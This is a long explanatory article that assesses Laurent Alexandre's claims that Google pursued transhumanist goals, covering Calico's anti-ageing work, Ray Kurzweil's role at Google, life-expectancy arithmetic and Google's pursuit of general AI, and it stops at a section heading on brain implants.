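# Laurent Alexandre on Google, Ray Kurzweil and Silicon Valley transhumanism

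## Who is Laurent Alexandre, and what did he claim about Google?

Laurent Alexandre is a French urologist and entrepreneur who writes and lectures on medicine, artificial intelligence and the future of the human species. From the early 2010s he told French audiences that Google was pursuing the aims of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to change human beings fundamentally, including their lifespan and intelligence. He said the company wanted to end death, build an intelligence greater than human intelligence, and connect the two intelligences.

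Alexandre came to the subject from medicine and business. A short biography by Aspen France lists degrees from Sciences Po, the business school HEC and the École nationale d'administration, the school for France's senior civil servants. He co-founded Doctissimo, a health information website for the public, and later headed DNAVision, a company that sequences human genomes, so he had a stake in the kind of medicine he was forecasting. *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle*, a 2017 profile in L'Obs, reports that he had sold Doctissimo almost ten years earlier and was preparing his seventh book.

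Over the years his books moved from ageing to artificial intelligence, and then to schooling:

- *La Mort de la mort* ("The death of death", 2011) is his essay on the defeat of ageing. It contains the line that follows him everywhere, that the man who will live 1,000 years is already alive.
- *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016) ("Do robots make love?") is a dispute in twelve questions between Alexandre and the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier. Alexandre defends the passage from a medicine that repairs people to one that augments them, and Besnier resists it.
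- *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The war of the intelligences", 2017) turns to artificial intelligence and what it means for schools; the 2019 paperback has the subtitle "how artificial intelligence will revolutionise education". A 2018 review of the book in the journal *Hegel* praised its groundwork on human intelligence and called its ideas about the future "very personal".
- *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* (paperback 2024) is the later edition. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now has the part that Google's founders used to play: he wants to create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, at the price of a dangerous world race.
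- *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* ("Will AI also kill democracy?") takes the argument into politics. European Scientist, in *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre*, introduced him to English readers with it.
- *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying", 2025), with Olivier Babeau, attacks the universities. Alexandre told 21News that they do nothing to prepare students for the shock of AI, and he recommends self-teaching and very short courses instead.

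### The terms and the people

*THE H+ SHIFT OF GOOGLE (PART 1/4)*, a 2014 Sogeti Labs post, described followers of the transhumanist movement as people who refuse to accept disease and death as fate and who want enhancing technologies to be widely available. Like Alexandre, it called Google one of the movement's main architects.

According to Alexandre and Besnier, transhumanists believe that *Homo sapiens* has invented machines that will overtake it, and that its only chance of keeping up is to improve itself through technology. On this view, extending life, strengthening AI and joining brains to machines are parts of a single project.

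In this account, the means are the NBIC technologies: nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the atomic scale; biotechnology, which alters living things; information technology; and cognitive science, which studies how the brain works. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, an American report from 2002, treated the four as a single wave of progress. Alexandre adopted this idea and based nearly all his forecasts on it.

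The American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term "singularity" for the point, which he puts at 2045, when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond prediction. Les clés de demain, in *Vivre avec les robots, entre mythe et réalité*, quoted his forecast that AI would by then be a billion times more powerful than all human brains together. Kurzweil first became known for electronics, including the synthesisers that bear his name, and later for predictions like these. The Observer, in *Are the robots about to rise?* (2014), reported that he took 150 pills a day and hoped to be immortal. He joined Google at the end of 2012 as a director of engineering, a title that Les clés de demain overstated as "chief engineer".

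Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google after meeting as doctoral students in computer science at Stanford. According to a TechCrunch article saved in *Google AI IOT Robots*, a user's collection on the bookmarking site Pearltrees, the singularity had long fascinated both men. Alexandre's claim, however, was about the company's purpose, not its founders' personal interests.

### The claim and the reasons he gave for it

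Alexandre gave the shortest version of his claim to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, a trade paper for pharmacists. He said that health systems had so far tried to cure diseases, but that GAFA (French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) was entering health care to abolish death. He said transhumanist ideology was behind Google's research, including that of Calico, the company Google founded in 2013 to study ageing. The aims of that ideology, he said, are to change man in order to "kill death", to create an artificial intelligence superior to human intelligence, and "then connect the two".

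In that formula, the three aims belong to the ideology, which supposedly drives Google's research. Elsewhere in the same article, Alexandre attributes aims directly to Google. He says the company wants to lead the world in neurotechnology and to fuse the neuron with the transistor. He also says it wants people to live longer so that the brain lasts as long as possible, and that its "ultimate objective" is to transfer the brain into computers. This idea, known as mind uploading, remains hypothetical.

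Alexandre said Google aimed to add 20 years to human life expectancy by 2035. He said that by the same year people might have nanorobots in their brains to speed up their connection to the internet, and that the transistor would overtake the human brain within 40 years. He also told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, that Calico's project was "quite officially" called "Kill death".

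Alexandre told the pharmacists that sensors and genome sequencing would make a patient's medical file a million times larger, and that Google was convinced it would be more useful than doctors in dealing with that much data. He said the smartphone could become the stethoscope of the twenty-first century and, in about fifteen years, take over much of the work and income of doctors and pharmacists.

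Alexandre estimated that the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen by a factor of three million in ten years. A sequenced genome has three billion bases, and he estimated that each patient's raw data would take up twenty terabytes and show about two million differences from the reference genome. No doctor can go through that in a fifteen-minute consultation, so someone has to supply software that can. Google was already good at sorting very large quantities of information. He also took the company seriously because he thought its directors could put together remarkable teams to carry out their ideas, according to Watching America's *What If Google Were to Save The World?*, which cites the newspaper Les Echos.

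This explains well why a search company would go into health, but it doesn't require transhumanism, since a firm that cared only about profit would want medical data and the tools to analyze it for the same reasons. Alexandre's further claim, that Google planned to fight death, depends on his third reason, the maturing of the NBIC technologies, and on his reading of what Google's leaders believed. He thought that because robotics, nanomedicine and AI were all advancing together, a rich company could now try to fulfill the old transhumanist wish to defeat death.

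### The story before Alexandre

The link between Google and Kurzweil had appeared in French well before Alexandre took it up. In spring 2009, more than three years before Google hired Kurzweil, Ariel Kyrou, a journalist and essayist who writes about technology and science fiction, published *La mutation androïde de Google*. He argued that an "insane imagination" lay behind the company's modest-looking products (Kyrou, 2009). He traced it to hopes at the end of the 1950s for strong AI, meaning machines with full human-like intelligence. He also pointed to a dogma in Kurzweil's circle that life is a kind of information, because it lies in how matter is organised and not in matter itself.

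From there Kyrou looked ahead one or two generations, to personal agents that would replace the PC, or even to a Google AI that would "live" through robots. These would be guardian angels that knew everything about their owners and might become their best friends. He wrote more about the company in a book, *Google God*. Bortzmeyer (2010), in a review of the same title, liked the book because Kyrou knew the subject and could criticise Google while explaining why it succeeded. Nine years after the first article, Kyrou (2018) still treated the company as a prime example of science-fiction thinking.

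Kyrou was interpreting what people at Google dreamt about. Alexandre described the dream as a programme with deadlines and death as its first target. His claim is easier to test, because a plan to add 20 years to life by 2035 should leave evidence in budgets, laboratories and death rates, while almost nothing Google does could disprove Kyrou's interpretation.

Kyrou's main evidence was Singularity University, which began as a summer school in 2009. Kurzweil co-founded it, and it had premises at NASA's Ames Research Center, near Palo Alto. It was less than the university its name suggests, and Boët (2020) calls it a "global knowledge enterprise" in *La Singularity University*. Google's support was financial. Kyrou says the company financed the school from June 2009, and the French technology blog Opinions Libres lists Google among several backers.

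Brin also took part through a device that The New York Times called the "BrinBot". *Merely Human?*, the newspaper's account of the school, opens on an evening when he used it to become "part man and part machine" before about 40 people. All this is decent evidence that Google's founders were friendly to Kurzweil's ideas before they employed him, but poor evidence of a corporate plan, since large companies sponsor many schools and conferences whose doctrines they never adopt.

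### The "secret strategy" interview

The most quoted title on this subject is "La stratégie secrète de Google apparaît…" ("Google's secret strategy is emerging…"), an interview with Alexandre that now circulates mainly through bookmarks. Pearltrees' *Artificial Intelligence* collection keeps the introduction and the questions, followed by the credit "Source: JDD papier", which suggests the interview ran in the print edition of Le Journal du Dimanche, a national Sunday newspaper. The exact issue is uncertain, but it probably dates from early 2014. The interview refers to a wave of company purchases by Google, and a second Pearltrees collection files it among reports of Google's January 2014 acquisitions of Nest and DeepMind.

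The interviewer says Alexandre considers Google the world's first embryo of artificial intelligence, then asks him what links the company to transhumanist ideology, what its sprawling growth is for, who controls it and whether it is already too late. The bookmarks do not include his full answers, so the headline is better evidence of how a newspaper presented him than of his reasoning.

The word "secret" also fits poorly with a later remark by Alexandre, which makes Google seem much less all-seeing than the headline does. In an interview with Miailhe (2018), in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, he said that AI's progress had surprised its own promoters, and that the leaders of Google and Facebook in particular had not seen it coming. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, since a company can have a long-term plan and still misjudge the pace.

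### From the lecture circuit to parliament

By then Alexandre had a large audience. He had an author's page at the news site Atlantico, gave interviews to the medical press and appeared live on the online channel Thinkerview in November 2017. The subtitle of one of his lectures, *Le recul de la mort* ("The retreat of death"), described immortality as close at hand. L'Obs counted him among the most sought-after speakers in France and reported that such speakers typically charged 5,000 to 12,000 euros a talk.

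The story also circulated without Alexandre's name. Watching America's *6 Good Reasons (Among Others) To Be Afraid of Google*, taken from the French press, says Google is trying to create a superman and Calico hopes to add 20 years to life expectancy by 2035. Alexandre's pharmacist readers had seen the same figure and date.

He has continued to appear in the French media since, though some of his opinions have changed. In about 2019 he told Le Quotidien du Médecin that medicine would remain a very fine profession and that AI did not threaten it at all. In November 2025, *Dr Laurent Alexandre : « Les études de médecine ne servent à rien »*, in What's Up Doc, reported that he was advising young people not to go to medical school because they would lose ten years of their lives there. In August 2026 he spoke on the national radio station RTL, in *Doctolib est meilleur en cybersécurité que l'État*,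 and reassured listeners about the medical booking company Doctolib and its research on patients' data.

Alexandre reached his widest audience through a parliamentary hearing on 19 January 2017, when the French parliament's joint science office held a day of evidence on artificial intelligence. The official record, in the annexes to *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), includes his full contribution. The video of it, a single fixed shot of about twenty minutes, drew a million views on Facebook within a week, and L'Obs soon put the count at 1.25 million.

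In that speech, Alexandre said that transhumanist ideology had fed "demiurgic impulses", a wish to play creator, in the world's Silicon Valleys. He also said that Brin, whom he called the boss of Google, intended to build machines that would reason, think and do things better than humans. Brin was by then president of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Sundar Pichai ran Google. Alexandre attributed the call to put microprocessors in human brains to Elon Musk, not to Google.

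He spent most of his time on economics. He argued that Google and the other platforms had billions of users whose data trained their systems for free, that Europe had nothing comparable, and that France was in danger of becoming a "digital colony". He cited a poll in which half of the French, and 68% of the young, would willingly entrust their health and their health data to GAFA. He had made this argument about health data before, but he now tied it to national sovereignty instead of immortality. He even told the parliamentarians that schools and training were more urgent than fantasies about strong AI, and he cited Yann LeCun, then a head of AI research at Facebook, for the view that nothing like *Terminator* was possible before 2035.

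Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who presided over the government's advisory council on employment, had just presented a study of automation and jobs, and Alexandre had said that it underestimated AI. Carrère-Gée, who was sitting next to him, objected that the speed at which a technology spreads depends on its cost and on social and ethical choices as well as on what engineers can do. Supermarkets, she said, had known for years how to automate their checkouts and had still not finished doing it. She added that she had brought the findings of a study, while the man beside her professed certainties. Alexandre replied, "I said that the future was unpredictable! I have no certainties."

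## Was Google trying to abolish death, as Alexandre said?

Google founded a company, Calico, to study ageing, and the people behind it hoped it would lengthen human life. But there is no sign that Google ever called the project "Kill death" or set a target of 20 extra years of life by 2035. Calico has since operated much like other biotechnology companies, and by mid-2026 no regulator had approved any of its drugs.

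### The name "Kill death"

Google announced Calico on 18 September 2013. Google (2013) described it as a company for "health and well-being, in particular the challenge of aging and associated diseases". Arthur Levinson, the chairman of Apple and a former chief executive of the biotechnology company Genentech, was to lead it. Page, then Google's chief executive, said he believed Google could improve millions of lives with some "moonshot thinking". Calico's first mission statement, quoted in *Google 'anti-aging' group has a website* (2014), was to understand "the biology that controls lifespan" and use that knowledge to help people live longer and healthier lives. Calico still uses almost the same wording, with "human aging" in place of "lifespan".

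None of this is close to "Tuer la mort", the name that Alexandre told Le Quotidien du Médecin was "quite official". The interview is undated, but he said in it that Google had created Calico in 2013, so he was speaking after the launch and probably after the press coverage of it.

That coverage is the most likely source of the phrase. TIME had an exclusive interview with Page, and its cover of 30 September 2013 read "Can Google Solve Death?" The cover story, *Google vs. Death*, joked that Apple had just announced a new iPhone, while Google had founded a company "that might one day defeat death itself". Those are the magazine's words, not Google's. Digital Trends then dropped the question mark and, citing TIME, wrote that Calico had one goal: "Solve death."

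"Kill death" is close to "solve death", but it also resembles the title of Alexandre's own book, *La Mort de la mort*, published two years before Calico existed. Nothing shows which he had in mind, but neither was an official name. Le Quotidien du Médecin, the newspaper that interviewed him, had covered the launch soberly. In its article *Google et Apple veulent s'attaquer au défi du vieillissement*, Page calls the project a long-term bet and hopes for real progress within a reasonable time.

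Alexandre told Le Quotidien du Médecin that Calico was sequencing and processing 20,000 billion pieces of data. If each piece is one byte, that is twenty terabytes, the same amount of raw data he elsewhere attributed to a single patient's genome. He was probably describing genome sequencing in general rather than anything he knew about Calico.

### Twenty years by 2035

The claim about 20 extra years is harder to attribute to Alexandre. In Le Quotidien du Pharmacien it appears in the reporter's own words, between two quotations from him, so he may have put it more carefully. The figure does not appear in Google's announcement, Page's interviews or Calico's mission statements, and no other Google source for it has turned up.

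The chemist Jean-Claude Bernier repeated the number in a column dated 5 December 2014 for L'Actualité chimique (2015), the magazine of the French chemical society. He gave no source. He wrote that he had come to transhumanism after a few books and talks, and he thought that Google had taken over Calico, which Google had in fact founded. This suggests that he got the number second-hand. Bernier admitted that such a "quasi-utopian" goal would be easy to mock if it came from anyone but the world's largest big-data organisation. He was therefore relying on Google's reputation to support a promise he could not trace to Google. He then treated the number as established, calculating that a baby born in 2014 would be 86 in 2100 and might live to 106 if Google succeeded.

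The number may come from a remark by Page. He told TIME (2013) that in some industries, including health care, an idea takes ten or 20 years to become real, and that Google should choose important goals so that they are "done" ten or 20 years later. Twenty years from 2013 is 2033. Someone could have turned the time needed to finish a project into years added to a life, though this is only a guess.

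Calico itself was less precise. Fight Aging!'s *A Discussion of Calico Labs* (2016) reprinted an article in which a Calico scientist, evidently the geneticist David Botstein, said he wanted people to live longer but did not know by how much. Even enthusiasts would have found a gain of 20 years by 2035 too much. Tally Health, a New York longevity company, surveyed experts on ageing and found them optimistic. *Expectativas realistas de cambios en la esperanza de vida humana promedio* nevertheless concluded that average life expectancy is unlikely to rise by more than ten years within 20 years.

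### What Google's leaders wanted

The best evidence for Alexandre's claim is Bill Maris's role in Calico. Maris ran Google Ventures, the company's investment fund, and had earlier managed a portfolio of biotechnology shares. According to Fortune's *New details on Google's anti-aging startup* (2013), Calico was Maris's idea. He had found hundreds of life sciences companies, all working on particular diseases. Calico would work on ageing itself, and Google agreed to pay for it.

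In *Immortality, Inc*, Walter describes Page, Brin, Maris and Levinson discussing the plan, which he calls the "Big Idea", after dinner at Page's house. Levinson did not yet know that the others wanted him to run it. The company's own history also begins with a dinner between Levinson and Google's founders, in late 2012, but doesn't mention Maris.

In March 2015 a Bloomberg Markets reporter asked Maris whether it was possible to live to 500, and he answered "Yes", according to The Atlas Society's *Google, les entrepreneurs et les 500 ans de vie* (2015). Friend (2017), in *Silicon Valley's quest to live forever* for The New Yorker, included him in an account of the attempt to make death "optional". So when Alexandre said that people at Google hoped for far more than a few extra years, he was right about at least Maris, who had proposed Calico. But Maris ran a fund, not Calico, and the company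 had not adopted what he thought possible as a target.

Page's own reasoning was more practical. He told TIME that solving cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, so that "in the aggregate, it's not as big an advance as you might think". This partly supports Alexandre, because Page was explaining why he wanted to aim at something larger than any one disease. But it also makes the 20-year target look very odd, since by Page's estimate it would have required gains equal to almost seven complete cures for cancer in 22 years. Page also told TIME that he was proposing to spend only a limited share of Google's money on speculative projects, comparable to what ordinary companies spend on research.

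Brin was even less enthusiastic. In the summer of 2014, he and Page spoke publicly with the investor Vinod Khosla, a conversation that Lorenzetti (2014) reported in *Google's Larry Page* a few days after it appeared on YouTube. Khosla asked whether Google might become a health company. According to the transcript, Khosla Ventures' *Fireside Chat with Google Co-Founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page*, Brin mentioned a contact lens for measuring glucose, which excited him, and then complained about regulation. Health was "just a painful business to be in", he said, and not necessarily how he wanted to spend his time. Brin then ran Google X, the laboratory for the company's riskiest projects, so he would have been an obvious person to lead a campaign against death if Google had been organising one.

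Page replied that he was "really excited" about Calico, which he called a "pretty independent effort" on health and longevity. He spoke longer about medical records. He guessed that letting any researcher search American patients' records would save 10,000 lives in the first year, but said privacy law made this almost impossible. His remarks are close to what Alexandre told the pharmacists about Google and patients' data, which makes that part of Alexandre's account better supported than the part about death.

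### What Calico has done

Calico opened its own laboratories in 2015. Its early recruits included Botstein and the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who had shown that changes to a single genetic pathway in roundworms affect how fast they age. According to Calico's *Our Story*, its researchers followed genetically varied mice to see how diet and genes affect lifespan, built a "yeast lifespan machine" to track the ageing of single cells, and studied the genetic data of half a million people in the UK Biobank. Their first paper was about circular DNA in yeast, and by 2026 they had published more than 200 papers.

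This is solid basic research, but people who did want to end ageing complained that it was not ambitious enough. Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for treatments to repair the damage of age, predicted in 2016 that Calico would map the biology in great detail and then try to slow ageing slightly with drugs.

Calico did most of its drug development with AbbVie, a large American pharmaceutical company. Each partner put in 250 million dollars initially, in September 2014, and another 500 million in 2018, according to BioSpace's *AbbVie Ends 11-Year Relationship With Calico, Lays Off 100+*. They renewed the agreement again in 2021, and Calico (2021) reported three programmes in clinical trials and more than 20 at an early stage. AbbVie alone had spent 1.75 billion dollars by 2022.

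The partnership's most important drug was fosigotifator. It activates eIF2B, a protein complex that cells need to make proteins, which dampens a stress response that may contribute to the death of nerve cells. The two companies tested it against ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Sean M. Healey & AMG Center Announces Update in ALS Platform Trial* (2025) reports that 155 patients received the main dose, 79 a higher dose and 126 a placebo. After 24 weeks, the main dose had not slowed the disease, based on a measure that combined survival with a score for everyday functions such as walking and speaking.

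At the higher dose, arm strength declined 32% more slowly than in the placebo group, and leg strength 62% more slowly. This is a reason for another trial, but little more. The group was small, and the researchers did not adjust the p-values (0.014 and 0.037) for the many measures they examined. The higher dose also failed on the main measure, as Calico (2025) acknowledged.

In November 2025 AbbVie ended the partnership. Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*, which relies on an internal email obtained by the news site STAT, reports about 100 job losses and attributes the decision to AbbVie's move away from small-molecule drugs. Over 11 years the partners had brought five drugs as far as clinical trials.

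Calico is still developing drugs. In May, Calico (2026) announced a partnership with a smaller company, Nexo Therapeutics, to look for drugs against age-related diseases. In June, Calico (2026) reported that the American drug regulator had given fosigotifator "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development, as a treatment for vanishing white matter disease. This extremely rare inherited illness destroys the brain's white matter and often begins between the ages of two and six. Calico is also testing an antibody against an inherited kidney disease and a drug against cancer.

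None of these trials measures whether healthy people live longer. Calico may still be working on ageing, because a company needs a disease on which to test its drugs, and the kidney antibody blocks a protein that Kenyon's team first studied as a possible way to influence ageing. But after 13 years, the company's results are papers and experimental treatments for particular illnesses, the kind of medicine that Alexandre said Google was leaving behind.

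### Could people live to 200?

Alexandre also made his own forecasts. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that a person who ages by one year comes only nine months closer to death, and that people would gain several decades of life by 2050. He said that living to 200 would soon be common and that some people might reach 1,000.

The nine-month figure comes from a real trend. Life expectancy, the average length of life implied by current death rates, had been rising in France by about three months a year for two decades, as Bernier also noted in his column. If a person's own expected lifespan grows at the same pace, they have only nine months less to live after each year that passes.

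Take someone aged 40 who has 40 years left. If the gain is *g* years for every year lived, the time remaining shrinks by 1 − *g* each year and runs out after 40/(1 − *g*) years. With a gain of three months, *g* is 0.25 and death comes after about 53 years, at the age of 93. Other gains produce very different ages:

| Remaining life gained per year | Age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| 3 months | 93 |
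| 6 months | 120 |
| 9 months | 200 |
| 11.5 months | 1,000 |
| 12 months | No limit |

The last row is what believers in radical life extension call longevity escape velocity, in which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life for every year that passes, so death never gets any nearer. Alexandre's figure is far below that. He said that death comes nine months closer each year, but for a 40-year-old to reach 200, it would have to come only three months closer each year for 160 years. His figure does not support his "several decades" by 2050 either, since it implies a gain of three months a year, which adds up to only about nine extra years from 2013 to 2050.

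By the same calculation, the target attributed to Google was extreme. A gain of twenty years between 2013 and 2035 is almost eleven months a year, and at that pace the 40-year-old would live to 480.

Alexandre could answer that he never expected the gain to stay at three months, because he thought the NBIC technologies would speed it up. That position is coherent, but the nine months then no longer support his forecast, which depends instead on treatments that do not yet exist. Researchers can return skin cells to an earlier state in the laboratory but are only beginning to try the idea on people. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that in an official trial in April 2026, a doctor in California injected an experimental substance into one eye of a man with advanced glaucoma. David Sinclair, a biologist who helped invent the substance, watched the injection.

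Even the age of 93 is probably too high. The calculation assumes that everyone lives the average lifespan, keeps the gain constant for half a century and applies a trend in life expectancy at birth to a person who is already 40. The last simplification matters a lot when the trend goes far back. Lemaitre (2024), in *La vieillesse en 2050*, notes that French life expectancy was 25 in the early eighteenth century, when half of all children died young, and has more than tripled since. Saving those children greatly raised the average but did not lengthen the lives of people who were already 40. A rising average also doesn't show that the maximum human lifespan is increasing. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122, and Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, still asks whether the human body has already reached its limits.

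The trend has also weakened. French life expectancy is now about 80 years for men and nearly 86 for women, according to the national statistics office, INSEE. Since 2014 it has risen by roughly a year for men and by less for women. A gain of three months a year would have added at least two and a half years. The slowdown extends beyond France. Three demographers used several models to estimate life expectancy for the generations born between 1939 and 2000, and every model showed that progress has slowed considerably, according to INED's *Declining improvement in life expectancy over the generations*.

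## Did Kurzweil and Google's founders set out to build superintelligence and join it to the brain?

Google's founders talked early on about machines more intelligent than people, and the company now works openly towards them, so Alexandre was largely right about the AI. The founders also imagined connecting AI to the brain, but the detailed forecasts were Kurzweil's, and the best-known attempts to build that connection belong to other companies. Alexandre offered no evidence that Google planned the last step, moving the mind into a computer.

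### What Alexandre said and what reporters wrote

Two of the best-known lines are not quotations from Alexandre. The "first embryo" of artificial intelligence is the interviewer's wording in the "secret strategy" article. The line about brain nanorobots in 2035 is a paraphrase by the reporter at Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, who wrote only that we "could" have them. The paraphrase was probably fair, because Alexandre says in the next quoted sentence that our children may well want such a thing even if it horrifies us.

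The boldest claims about Google, however, are in Alexandre's own words. They concern the merging of neuron and transistor and the "objectif ultime" of transferring the brain into computers. He cited no Google project or statement for either claim. He also didn't mention Kurzweil, although Kurzweil had long argued that people should try to stay alive until technology could extend their lives further.

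### Kurzweil's job at Google

Kurzweil announced in December 2012, at 64, that he was joining Google. Page had recruited him personally, and they agreed on a one-sentence job description, "to bring natural language understanding to Google". That meant getting computers to work with the meaning of ordinary sentences, which is useful to a search company regardless of its founders' views on transhumanism.

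French writers often made Kurzweil's job at Google sound much grander. In her public lecture *Le transhumanisme, les N.B.I.C*, Jacq (2016) called him "directeur de l'ingénierie" and said this made him number three in the company. Guillebaud (2017), in *Techno-prophètes ou savants fous ?*, gave him the same title but not the rank. Jacq doesn't attribute the rank to Alexandre, whom she mentions only elsewhere in the lecture, as a prophet of almost eternal life.

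The mistake probably began with the English title. Google had many directors of engineering, but "director of engineering" without an article can sound like the head of the whole department, especially in French. The AFP news agency's headline, *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012), encouraged that reading. In any case, Google's top three places were taken: Page was chief executive, Eric Schmidt was executive chairman and Brin was the other founder.

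Google's own research blog gives a better idea of the work. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) described a feature that suggests short answers to emails. Kurzweil signed the post as "Engineering Director, Google Research". The first version, which Google had launched a year earlier in another email app, read each message word by word and composed a reply the same way, which took a lot of computing power. The new version turned longer stretches of the message into lists of numbers and compared them with possible replies more or less all at once.

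Their example was the message "That interesting person at the cafe we like gave me a glance." If the glance was friendly, a suitable reply might be "Cool!"

The email feature was a long way from superintelligence, but it was related to Kurzweil's larger ambitions. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argued that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, and that machines built on the same plan could become superintelligent. The feature also used a hierarchy, and Strope and Kurzweil said that human understanding of language had inspired it. Kurzweil may well have regarded it as a small step towards an artificial mind. For Google it was also a way to help people answer email on their phones.

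Kurzweil still works at Google. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, call him a former Google engineer, but Subsense (2026), a start-up he advises, introduced him in September 2026 as "a principal researcher and AI visionary at Google". MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Ray Kurzweil*, gives the same title. The title suggests an eminent researcher with considerable freedom, but doesn't indicate that he runs the company's strategy.

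### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil predicted links between brains and computers long before he joined Google. In 2003 testimony on nanotechnology, quoted by Subsense, he said that nanobots would make better "brain extenders" than surgical implants. In a 2014 TED talk, he described connecting the neocortex to a synthetic one "in the cloud" (on remote computers).

Kurzweil described the full sequence to Friend in 2017 as a series of "bridges". He said that current medicine slows ageing a little, and that in about 15 years regenerated organs and personalised cancer therapies would do more. In the 2030s, robots the size of blood cells would repair the body from inside. Other robots would then connect the brain to the cloud and expand human intelligence. The 2035 nanorobots in the pharmacists' paper fit this timetable so well that Kurzweil is their most likely source, directly or indirectly.

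Kurzweil's forecast ends with the singularity. By 2045, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, people will be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold". Leroux and Larivée report that he has since brought the date forward to 2030. They may have confused it with his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, since a Hungarian news report from September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, says he stands by both 2029 and 2045.

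Google employed Kurzweil, who made these forecasts under his own name in testimony, lectures and interviews, but no statement has turned up in which the company adopted them. His influence sometimes reached beyond his own work, since Maris discussed the idea for Calico with him and found him enthusiastic, according to Friend. But Maris was seeking encouragement from a well-known colleague, which is weak evidence that Kurzweil was directing anything.

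Direct links between brains and machines were not only Kurzweil's idea. The American report on NBIC convergence promised fast connections of this kind in 2002, and Jacq quotes its prediction that, with the right decisions and investments, all its visions could come true within twenty years, or by 2022.

Kurzweil has earned some attention as a forecaster. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that in 1990 he expected a computer to beat a human at chess by 2000, and that one did in 1997. In 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, though some independent estimates are much lower. His successes with computers are weak evidence for his brain forecasts, which also depend on surgery, safety trials and a far better understanding of neurons.

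### Did Google seek general AI?

Google did, and its founders said so well before Alexandre. In 2004 Brin told Newsweek that people would be better off with all the world's information attached directly to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own. According to Steven Levy's history of Google, *In the Plex* (2011), Page that same year imagined an implant that would supply the answer when its owner thought about a fact. These remarks are the best support for Alexandre's claim because they cover both superintelligence and its connection to the brain. But Brin and Page owned a search engine, and they were describing a perfect one in the distant future.

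Brin was more careful ten years later. In the 2014 conversation with Khosla, he said people should presume that someday we will be able to make machines that reason, think and do things better than we can. Alexandre used almost the same words before the French parliament in 2017, but said Brin intended to build such machines, when Brin had only predicted that it would be possible.

The quarrel between Page and Musk is more revealing. Musk says he argued for safeguards to stop AI from eliminating humanity, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk later became a competitor in AI, so he is not a neutral source, but the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, gave a similar account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). A post on a philosophy forum goes further, saying Page thinks machines should be superior to humans, but the post is anonymous and summarises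 only one side's story, so it is poor evidence for that.

Google's purchases matter more than any of these conversations. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders, among them Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had set out to build general AI, a system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo then mastered go, a board game with more than 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. Leroux and Larivée note that its successors learned to play chess, shogi and Atari video games without prior instructions. Alexandre therefore had good reason in the mid-2010s to tell French audiences that Google wanted much more than a better search engine.

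But Alexandre told Miailhe, in the interview for the Veolia Institute's review, that AI's rise had surprised Google's leaders, which is hard to reconcile with a "secret strategy". Later events suggest that Google did misjudge how general AI would arrive. Hassabis said that 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, was a wake-up call, according to Fortune (2026). Until then Google had kept two leading AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. It merged them because even Google did not have enough computing power for two such projects.

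Google had the ambition to build superintelligence and much of the talent, but it was probably pursuing several approaches rather than following one plan. It divided its best researchers and its computers for nine years, then changed course because of a competitor's chatbot.

Google now talks openly about the goal. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He means a system with all human cognitive abilities, and has proposed a hard test: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. In November, Legg provisionally put the chance of a "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Neither forecast covers superintelligence, which would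 be a further step.

The two men work at a company that has been tightening its control of DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, received the lesser title of senior vice president, and some DeepMind employees saw this as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit.

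### Was transhumanism the motive?

Alexandre was not the only French observer who thought so. Opinions Libres' *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité* (2015) said that Google's founders "seem to be perfect followers" of the ideology of the singularity, a tentative judgment inferred from their investments. It also said that founders in this field have both business and personal motives, which is more cautious than Alexandre's claim that the ideology was driving the research.

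The same article described similar work elsewhere. IBM had built a chip with a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections, about as close as anyone had come to merging the neuron and the transistor in silicon. Microsoft was working on AI, and the Pentagon's research agency was funding advances in robotics and machine learning. If organisations with such different leaders were all investing in the same technologies, profit and military competition are enough to explain most of that investment.

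Page's side of the quarrel with Musk also fits badly with Alexandre's account. According to Alexandre, transhumanists want to improve humans so that they can keep up with machines. If Page really thought that digital life was the next stage of evolution, he had less need to improve anyone, because he could accept machines as our successors. Musk, who objected to Page's view, went on to found a company to join humans and machines.

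### Brain implants

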